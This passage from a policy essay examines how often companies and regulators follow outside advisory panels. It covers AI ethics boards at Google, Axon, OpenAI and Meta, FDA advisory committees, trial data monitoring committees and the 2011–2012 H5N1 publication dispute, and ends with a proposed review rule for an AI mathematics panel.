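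The objections to Google's council concerned its members. Google employees petitioned against Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, arguing that her views contradicted the company's stated values. The Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that a drone company executive's presence also revived worries about military uses of AI. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew because he did not think the council was the right forum for him. According to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, computer scientist Joanna Bryson, another member, said she knew worse about one of the others.

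On 4 April Google wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted" and closed it, though the company could have replaced one member or let the remaining seven choose a new one. It promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council had published no advice, so there is nothing to compare with Google's later conduct.

Google chose all eight members of the council itself. The employees who objected may well have been right about the membership, but the dispute left the company with no outside council. Google continued to answer the questions the council was meant to consider, which Time describes as "knotty".

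### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2019 its AI Ethics Board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. The company had not yet put the feature on sale, so the advice was fairly easy to follow. Still, the members who later resigned recalled in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions.

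In the spring of 2022 Axon consulted the board about a pilot programme for drones armed with Tasers. The Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* reports that the board voted against the pilot because the company had not considered all the safety risks. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then proposed Taser drones as a way to stop mass shootings. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) quotes him as saying, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality".

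Smith's plan went well beyond the pilot the board had rejected. Axon would station the drones in advance at places where shootings might occur and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), the Policing Project's press release accompanying the resignations, accuses Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult the board. Smith said he had wanted a public debate. Barry Friedman, one of the members who left, replied in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon could not have produced anything for a couple of years, and he saw no reason it could not have spoken to the board first.

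Nine members resigned on 6 June, at least two-thirds of the total, which the Washington Examiner gives as 12 and Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives as 13. Axon paused the project at almost the same time. In his statement, Smith regretted that members had withdrawn before he could address their technical questions, so he already knew they were leaving.

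The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but Axon faced other pressure too. The EFF (2022), a digital rights organisation with a staff member on the board, also thanked the many people who had protested on social media. Some of them would have protested even if Axon had had no ethics board. The board's private vote had no visible effect on Smith's plans, but the public row stopped them within days.

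Axon had agreed only to pause its plan for Taser-armed drones. Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that the company later bought a maker of military drones. The purchase suggests that the dispute had not ended Axon's interest in drones, though it does not prove that the company revived the plan.

### OpenAI's well-being council and the adult mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025 in a document of the same name. Its members study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. OpenAI asked them to give advice, pose questions and help define healthy use of ChatGPT and of Sora, its video generator. It had already consulted many of them informally that year, for example about parental controls.

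A few hours after OpenAI introduced its council of wellbeing advisors, Sam Altman announced on social media that ChatGPT would get a mode for erotic conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had not told his own employees beforehand and that some of them were frustrated, particularly by the timing. Even if OpenAI had discussed the idea with individual members earlier, the new council had no chance to deliberate before the announcement.

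When the council did give its opinion, all eight members reportedly warned against the adult mode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, they expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would almost certainly get access. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

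OpenAI went on developing the adult mode. At one stage its age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. In early March 2026 the company indefinitely postponed the launch, which it had planned for the first quarter. It said that it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical difficulties had also contributed to the delay. It said it still intended to release the adult mode.

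The postponement gave the council most of what it wanted, at least for a time. Its warning may have been among the internal concerns, or may have supported employees who already had doubts. But a faulty age check is reason enough to delay a product for adults, and OpenAI might have delayed it without consulting anyone. Outsiders know about the council's opposition only because someone described it to a newspaper. OpenAI did not publish the advice or a reply to it, so nobody can calculate uptake for this panel.

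### Meta's Oversight Board and its two success rates

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board a power that the other four panels lacked. When a user appeals against Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, the Board can overrule the company, and Meta has to comply. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the Board also recommends changes to the rules for billions of users, but Meta may reject these. The Board can therefore only advise on the policy that caused a dispute, although the policy usually matters much more than the single post.

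Meta and the Oversight Board each publish a figure for how many of the Board's recommendations the company takes up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of the 326 recommendations the company had answered by 31 December 2025, or about 261. The Board's five-year review in December 2025 gave 75% of more than 300, according to mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025).

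The percentages are close, but they measure different things. Meta counts recommendations it has committed to implement or to assess for feasibility, so its 80% could include ideas it looked into and rejected. The Board counts recommendations Meta has implemented. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) included partial implementation in that count, and the five-year figure may too.

Suppose Meta's Oversight Board makes ten recommendations. Meta carries out four in full and three in part, studies one before dropping it, and refuses two. Depending on what they count, Meta could accurately report 80% (everything it implemented or studied), the Board 70% (full or partial implementation), and a critic 40% (full implementation only).

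Neither figure comes from a third party. The Board writes that it verifies implementation "through published information", much of which Meta supplies. According to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the Oversight Board also examines implementation with data of its own choosing. It found, for example, that Instagram posts containing a slogan against Iran's supreme leader rose by 29% after a ruling about protests there. A change in users' posts is better evidence than a company's statement that it has changed a rule, although a new wave of protests could also have raised the number.

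Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company followed the Board's guidance on telling users when it had removed their content because a government reported it as illegal. By Meta's measurements, the share of these users it notified rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

Meta also publishes a status for individual recommendations. Its appendix for the second half of 2025 covers 89 of them, probably those still open then. Meta marked 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term, and two as needing no further updates. These numbers cannot confirm or refute the 75%, because they leave out most of the 326. But they show how slowly a large company can move even when it has agreed to do something. They also let readers follow a single recommendation from one report to the next, though Meta and the Board have agreed to replace the quarterly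 reports with half-yearly ones (Meta, 2025).

### How much five cases can prove

Five well-known panels are not a reliable guide to how often companies follow advice. If a company quietly drops a bad product after a private warning, journalists have nothing to report, and a panel that stops meeting after two uneventful sessions also leaves little trace. Even a random sample of five would be too small to tell us much. If companies followed their panels' main advice 55% of the time, about one such sample in twenty would contain only companies that followed it.

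The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one rule. DeepMind's reviewers had a budget, could speak freely and received public replies, and they dealt with a small unit that badly needed hospitals to trust it. Any of these could explain why the unit listened. A single case can still show one way an arrangement can fail, and several of these failures would be just as possible in a panel on mathematics.

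### Asking before the announcement

Smith and Altman each announced a product plan before their advisers had discussed it. The advisers were then asking a chief executive to back down in public, which is much harder than asking him to change a draft. DeepMind also brought in its reviewers late, appointing them the year after it signed its first data agreement with the Royal Free, so they could only help improve later agreements.

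Meta has recently done better by asking the Board what to consider before expanding Community Notes, a system in which users add context to other people's posts, beyond the United States. The Board can influence where and how Meta introduces the feature, although Meta may still ignore the Board's advice.

Early consultation is not enough by itself. Axon asked its board about a drone pilot program, received a clear no, and announced something bigger. But late advice is often useless, and probably more so for research than for products. Axon could pause its drones and OpenAI could leave its adult mode unreleased for months, whereas once a laboratory announces a theorem, other mathematicians know that somebody has proved it.

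### Published advice and written replies

DeepMind and Meta, the two companies that answered recommendations in public, made most of the changes that outsiders can trace to a panel. This is partly because their records are easier to search. A company that agrees to publish its replies is probably also more willing than most to take advice, so publishing them may reflect that willingness more than it leads the company to change.

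Public replies do make some kinds of evasion visible. Anyone can compare King's letter of June 2018 with the reviewers' recommendations and see that he did not address their worry about Alphabet. The same comparison isn't possible for OpenAI's council. Most people did not learn that Axon's members had voted against the pilot until members resigned.

A company that replies "We will explore this" commits itself to almost nothing, and King and Meta have both given versions of that reply. A reply is more useful if the company accepts the recommendation, accepts a stated part of it, or rejects it, and gives a date by which it will have acted. DeepMind came close to this on governance in 2017, when it agreed to the panel's requests about pay and terms of office and promised written rules by October.

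Replies are also of little use if the company can abolish the panel that checks them. Google ended its own council, and its takeover of Streams ended DeepMind's review panel. Neither group had a formal way to prevent this. DeepMind's reviewers had identified the danger in writing but could not make the company act.

### What a resignation can do

Resignation is the one form of pressure that even a panel without powers has. The company loses some of the reputation it hoped to gain from having advisers, and the resignations draw attention to the decision that prompted them. Members who resign also lose their access. The nine who resigned from Axon's panel gave up their say over every other product the company was developing, including any on which it might have listened to them.

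The resignations from Axon's board were effective for reasons that will not always apply. Nine members left on the same day with a joint statement, while journalists were already writing about Smith's plan, and they could explain exactly what they objected to. Axon would have had much less trouble if one member had left when there was little press coverage, or under a confidentiality agreement that covered the plan. Acquisti's departure from Google's council mattered mainly because employees were campaigning against another member that same week.

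Threatening to resign is often more useful than resigning, because a company that believes its advisers may leave has a reason to bargain with them, and it loses that reason once they have gone. The threat is most convincing from people who do not need the position. DeepMind's first reviewers were unpaid, had public reputations and were free to talk to the press, so they had little to lose by leaving, much like AGMAI's members.

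How much the company depends on its advisers matters just as much. Google evidently found its staff harder to ignore than its council, because it needed the employees every day and could manage without the eight outsiders. Axon was embarrassed enough to pause one project when nine of its advisers resigned. But having already left, they could not resign in protest when it later bought the maker of military drones.

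## How far expert committees sway decisions in medicine and biosecurity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put hundreds of decisions about medicines to committees of outside experts and publishes their votes, so researchers have far more data on these committees than on the few company panels that journalists have written about. The FDA may reject its committees' advice, just as OpenAI may reject AGMAI's, but it usually follows it. The FDA might have made most of the same decisions without the committees, so this agreement does not prove that their advice changed its mind.

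### Why 88% agreement can hide a small influence

Suppose a regulator decides whether to approve 100 drugs. For each drug, its own scientists write a recommendation, a panel of outsiders then votes, and finally the regulator decides. The decision matches the panel's vote in 88 cases and departs from the scientists' recommendation in 16. If the regulator would have followed its scientists whenever there was no panel, the panel can have changed at most 16 outcomes, far fewer than the 88 matches might suggest.

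The true number is probably lower. In this invented example, the regulator goes against both its scientists and the panel in two of the 16 cases, perhaps because new data arrived.

| | Decision matches the panel | Decision differs from the panel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the scientists | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| Decision differs from the scientists | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

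Only the 24 cases in which the panel and the scientists disagreed are useful for judging the panel's influence, since the 74 in which everybody agreed are no evidence of it. The regulator sided with the panel in 14 of the 24 (58%), but some of those 14 decisions could have had another cause, such as a new director who overruled the scientists for her own reasons.

The limit of 16 applies only to changes between the scientists' recommendation and the decision. Scientists who expect outsiders to question them in public may write a more careful recommendation, and a company may repair a weak application before the hearing. A panel could also discourage a director from overruling the scientists, which would look as if the panel had made no difference.

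### What the FDA did after its committees voted

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted on a medical product. The FDA's action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of them. The FDA was stricter than the committee 62 times and more lenient 21 times, according to Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019). MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency departed from 23% of favourable recommendations and 19% of unfavourable ones.

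In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 (88%) of the 298 meetings where they could compare the two. In contrast to the earlier study, they found that when the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient.

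Most of this contradiction comes from how long the researchers followed the FDA's decisions. Zhang and colleagues followed them for one year. Daval and colleagues checked after one year and again on 30 November 2022, when many drugs had had several more years to win approval.

| New drugs in Daval and colleagues' study | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable vote, drug approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
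| Unfavourable vote, drug not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| FDA stricter than the committee | 22 | 5 |
| FDA more lenient than the committee | 8 | 20 |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, the FDA had been stricter than the committees in 22 of 30 disagreements, close to the three quarters that Zhang and colleagues found. By the later date, it had been more lenient in 20 of 25.

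When the FDA approves a drug long after an unfavourable committee vote, it may be responding to new evidence rather than rejecting the committee's advice. Half of the drugs approved after such a vote waited at least 700 days, long enough for a company to run another trial, compared with a median of 74 days after a favourable vote. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members would have changed their minds. In six of the eight cases where a committee voted twice, it switched from no to yes, and the FDA then approved the drug.

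The FDA and its committees would also agree fairly often by chance. The committees favoured 71% of the 207 new drugs in the later count, and the FDA approved 78%. If each had decided at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 62% of the time. Since both look at the same trials, they should agree considerably more often than that even if neither influences the other.

How often the FDA agreed with its advisory committees varied with the type of decision. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the FDA departed from 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. According to Brennan, in 12 of these cases the FDA did not take the measure within a year. Daval and colleagues counted agreement in 23 of 26 safety votes, but they covered only drugs and allowed more time for the FDA to act.

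The FDA also departed more often from the advice of divided committees. A united committee may be harder to overrule, or the evidence before divided committees may have supported either decision. Zhang and colleagues found no link between members' conflicts of interest and how often the FDA disagreed with a committee, but this does not show that conflicts are harmless. If a committee with conflicts gave bad advice and the FDA followed it, the study would count this as agreement.

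Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that the FDA followed the majority within a year in 75 of 88 drug meetings, or 85%. Half of the voters were temporary members who had joined for a particular meeting. Only the temporary members agreed with the FDA's later action in 12 meetings, and only the permanent members did in 6. The difference in overall agreement between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Still, anyone who chooses half the voters for each meeting could influence the result, and the researchers wanted to know how temporary members are identified.

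### Looking for cases where the panel made the difference

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions. The committees may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it would have done anyway, or the FDA may organise the meetings to favour the decision it wants. Counting votes and decisions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

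*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of FDA approvals and found only one designed to estimate the influence of committee votes. In that study, Lavertu and Weimer used decisions from 1997 to 2006 and controlled for factors such as a drug's novelty and interest group activity. The FDA was more likely to approve a drug, and approved it sooner, when a larger share of the committee had voted for it. This is better evidence of influence than a simple agreement rate. But a drug with impressive trial results will win more votes and also impress the FDA's own scientists, and the controls may not fully account for this.

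The FDA publishes its scientists' views before many meetings, so readers can find cases where those scientists disagreed with the panel. One case is Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma (a skin cancer), which the FDA had already rejected twice. Its reviewers called the trial data "not interpretable" in documents for a meeting in July 2026. The committee still voted 10 to 3 for the treatment, according to BioSpace's *Third time's the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*. The FDA approved it on 6 August, a week after the vote, according to Gardner (2026), *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*.

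Replimune would belong among the 14 cases in the invented table where the decision matches the panel's view but not the scientists'. The vote may well have persuaded the FDA to approve the drug, but the agency also had new leaders. According to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*, they had been reversing their predecessors' decisions on several other treatments before the committee met. They may already have wanted to approve the drug, and the vote may only have given them public support for doing so.

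Moderna's flu vaccine is a much weaker test of a committee's influence. The FDA's reviewers were largely positive about it before the vaccine committee voted 9 to 0 in its favour, according to BioSpace's *Moderna's mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*. Any study of how often the FDA agrees with its committees would count an approval after that vote as agreement, although the committee had hardly anything to change.

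Vote counts also leave out members' doubts. Lawrence Schwartz, a radiologist on the Replimune committee, called the evidence "messy data" but voted yes. A researcher who counts only votes would treat him the same as a member who thought the trial was excellent.

### When the regulator stops asking

The FDA usually does not have to consult a committee about a drug, and it has consulted them less and less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 but 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Forrest and colleagues cite a study in which the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

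This makes the agreement rate harder to interpret. If the FDA consulted committees only when it was confident of their support, agreement would be close to 100% and influence close to zero. If it consulted them only when it was undecided, the same rate might reflect considerable influence. Forrest and colleagues suspect that selective use accounts for at least part of the agreement.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he would like to stop holding expert committee meetings on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*) that the meetings were redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that meetings let outsiders comment before the agency decides, while the letters explain decisions it has already made. The FDA's commissioner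 had meanwhile organised panels of handpicked scientists who shared his views on subjects such as hormone replacement therapy.

The FDA went against three of its seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to an investment bank's count reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to prove a change, because at the old rate the FDA would still go against three or more of seven about 9% of the time. The fall in meetings is clearer. Before 30 April 2026, no committee had met on a drug for nine months, McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

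An AI company can avoid unwelcome advice in the same way, by leaving a subject out of its panel's remit. OpenAI left out the pace of its mathematical research. A high uptake rate would not reveal such an omission.

### Committees that watch a trial while it runs

In 2019 an FDA committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for results from a later trial before approving selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA approved it anyway. MedCity News reports that the later trial's independent monitoring board had given the agency confidential early results.

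A clinical trial's advisory board, usually called a data monitoring committee, is a small group of outsiders who follow the trial and advise its sponsor, the company or hospital responsible for it. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know who is receiving the new drug, but the committee can compare the treatment groups' results before the trial ends. It can recommend stopping early if the drug is clearly helping or harming people. Keeping these results from the sponsor prevents it from changing the trial to suit them.

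Members of a clinical trial's monitoring committee see data on a schedule, whether or not the sponsor asks for advice. *Campath, calcineurin inhibitor reduction and chronic allograft nephropathy (3C) study* describes a kidney transplant trial whose committee reviews unblinded results twice a year. *Assessment of remifentanil for rapid sequence induction and intubation*, the plan for a French anaesthesia trial, has the committee check safety after every 400 patients. The sponsor appoints that committee's three members, as AI companies often do with their panels, but the members must have no connection to the research.

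A charter sets out the committee's work before the trial begins. For example, *PROCalcitonin-based algorithm for antibiotic use in Acute Pancreatitis (PROCAP)* provides for a charter, meetings every six months and confidential recommendations. In Germany, the drug regulator and the ethics committee must check the charter when deciding whether to approve a trial, as Fischer (2020) explains in *Das Data Monitoring Committee*.

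### A stopping rule with numbers

Many trials also have a preset stopping boundary, which is the strength of evidence the committee needs before it recommends ending the trial early. Suppose a trial plans to enrol 2,000 patients, half on a new heart drug and half on a placebo, and the committee looks at the results for the first 1,000. In the placebo group, 100 of 500 patients (20%) have died, compared with 70 of 500 (14%) in the drug group, a difference of 6 percentage points.

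The committee compares this with the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the drug had no effect. The death rate in both groups together is 170 out of 1,000, or 0.17, so the standard error is

√[0.17 × 0.83 × (1/500 + 1/500)] ≈ 0.024.

The observed difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and this trial's rule requires at least three to stop at an interim look, so the committee recommends continuing. A sponsor who saw these figures might want to stop and announce a success, because researchers who look only once, at the end of a trial, commonly accept anything above 1.96 as statistically significant. With 100 deaths in the placebo group, the committee would have recommended stopping only if the drug group had 64 or fewer deaths.

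The stricter limit is necessary because every extra look at the data makes an impressive result more likely to appear by chance. If a committee checked five times at equal intervals and stopped whenever the difference exceeded 1.96 standard errors, it would wrongly find an effect in about 14% of trials of a useless drug, instead of 5%. Choosing the limit beforehand also prevents the sponsor from arguing, after seeing 70 deaths, that 2.5 standard errors is enough.

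The rule does not force the sponsor to act, since the committee only advises. But some trials make advice awkward to ignore. In a Dutch trial for teenagers with bowel disease, *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the sponsor must send any advice it does not fully follow to the ethics committee and explain why. This is close to the duty to reply that AGMAI lacks, but the explanation goes to another body with its own responsibility for the patients.

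Outsiders cannot calculate how often sponsors follow these committees' advice, as they can for the FDA, because the advice is usually confidential. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* cites earlier research that found too little published information about the committees' work. Sponsors have strong reasons to comply, particularly with a warning of harm, because continuing the trial could injure patients and expose the sponsor to legal claims. But a count of recommendations and responses would be better evidence of compliance than these incentives are.

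### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on biological research that somebody could misuse. In late 2011 it reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed many of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a substitute for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

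The journals' editors asked the board for a review, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. There was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at this stage because of possible misuse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board as writing that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication".

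*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the board gave this advice to the health department, which was to request shortened versions of the papers. The plan also allowed authorised researchers to see the full details, so somebody had to decide who qualified and deliver them to researchers in many countries.

In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread. The board changed its mind and recommended publishing both in full, having concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. But one member, Ken Berns, gives another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He says the board had found that it "couldn't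 make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sharing the details and no agency was willing to run one.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the journals had planned to publish in March, so the board's intervention probably delayed the papers by one to three months. It may also have led the researchers to explain their results more fully. It did not keep the methods secret, which was the main purpose of the board's unanimous vote.

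The researchers stopped the experiments for much longer. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause in work that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they extended the pause and lifted it a year after announcing it. They acknowledged that their decision came amid an "intense public debate". The board had helped start that debate, but so had Fouchier, who had described his results at a conference before either paper appeared.

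The board's older advice had more lasting effects. In June 2007 it proposed a framework for overseeing dangerous research, and in late 2011 it was still waiting for an official response, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. In March 2012 the government issued a policy that required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy drew on the board's definition of research that needs special care. Anyone measuring uptake in 2011 would have concluded that the government had ignored the framework. The public row probably made the government act, but the board had already developed many of the ideas behind the policy.

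### Which of these conditions AI panels have

The committees in medicine and biosecurity get their weight from different arrangements, and none has all of them.

| Condition | FDA drug committees | Data monitoring committees | US biosecurity board, 2011 | AI laboratories' panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator involved | Yes; the FDA receives the advice and can refuse approval | In some countries, regulators check the charter | The government took the advice, but journals published the papers | None has to act on AGMAI's advice |
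| Routine access | Only when the FDA calls a meeting | Yes, on a schedule | No; the board saw finished papers | AGMAI has no right to records; METR has staff inside Anthropic |
| Rules fixed beforehand | Procedures, but no pass mark for drugs | Charter, often with a stopping boundary | No precedent for withholding such papers | Safety policies exist, but the companies apply them |
| Public vote | Usually | No | The board announced its unanimous recommendation | AGMAI publishes recommendations without votes |

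The most important difference between the FDA's committees and AGMAI is probably that the FDA's committees advise a regulator. A drug company cannot sell its product in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it has to care about a committee vote that may affect the decision. The FDA also has less to lose than the company from accepting an unfavourable recommendation. OpenAI is in the position of both the regulator and the company, because it decides whether to follow advice about its own results.

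A committee's public vote does not bind a regulator, but it lets outsiders see when the regulator goes against the committee's advice. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it. The vote gave critics a clear record of the advice the FDA had overruled, and Congress later investigated. A company might take AGMAI's recommendations more seriously if AGMAI published how many of its nine members supported each one. However, the FDA's treatment of divided committees suggests that close votes would give the company an easier excuse to do nothing.

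Scheduled access would help even without a regulator, because the biosecurity board might have found a better solution if it had seen the bird flu experiments before the researchers finished them. METR's staff inside Anthropic have access closer to that of a data monitoring committee. AGMAI's members have no such access to a run at OpenAI and could not currently recommend stopping it after the first 500 problems.

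Business of Government recommends several less expensive conditions for government advisers, including well-worded questions, enough time to deliberate and a way to explain disagreements between an agency and its advisers. AI companies could provide all of these, and could also set the rules for a review before anyone sees the results. OpenAI refused to disclose its danger thresholds for gpt-oss, so METR had no equivalent of a clinical trial's stopping boundary.

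AGMAI could try a simple version at the next large release of proofs by agreeing on a rule with OpenAI. Referees would read a random sample of 45 manuscripts that have no Lean code, and the company would hold back the rest for further checks if three or more contained serious errors. The rule would delay the release at most about one time in a hundred if 1% of the manuscripts were faulty, and more than 95% of the time if 15% were. OpenAI could still ignore the result, but if both sides had published the rule beforehand, it could not claim after seeing four serious errors that it had always considered four acceptable.
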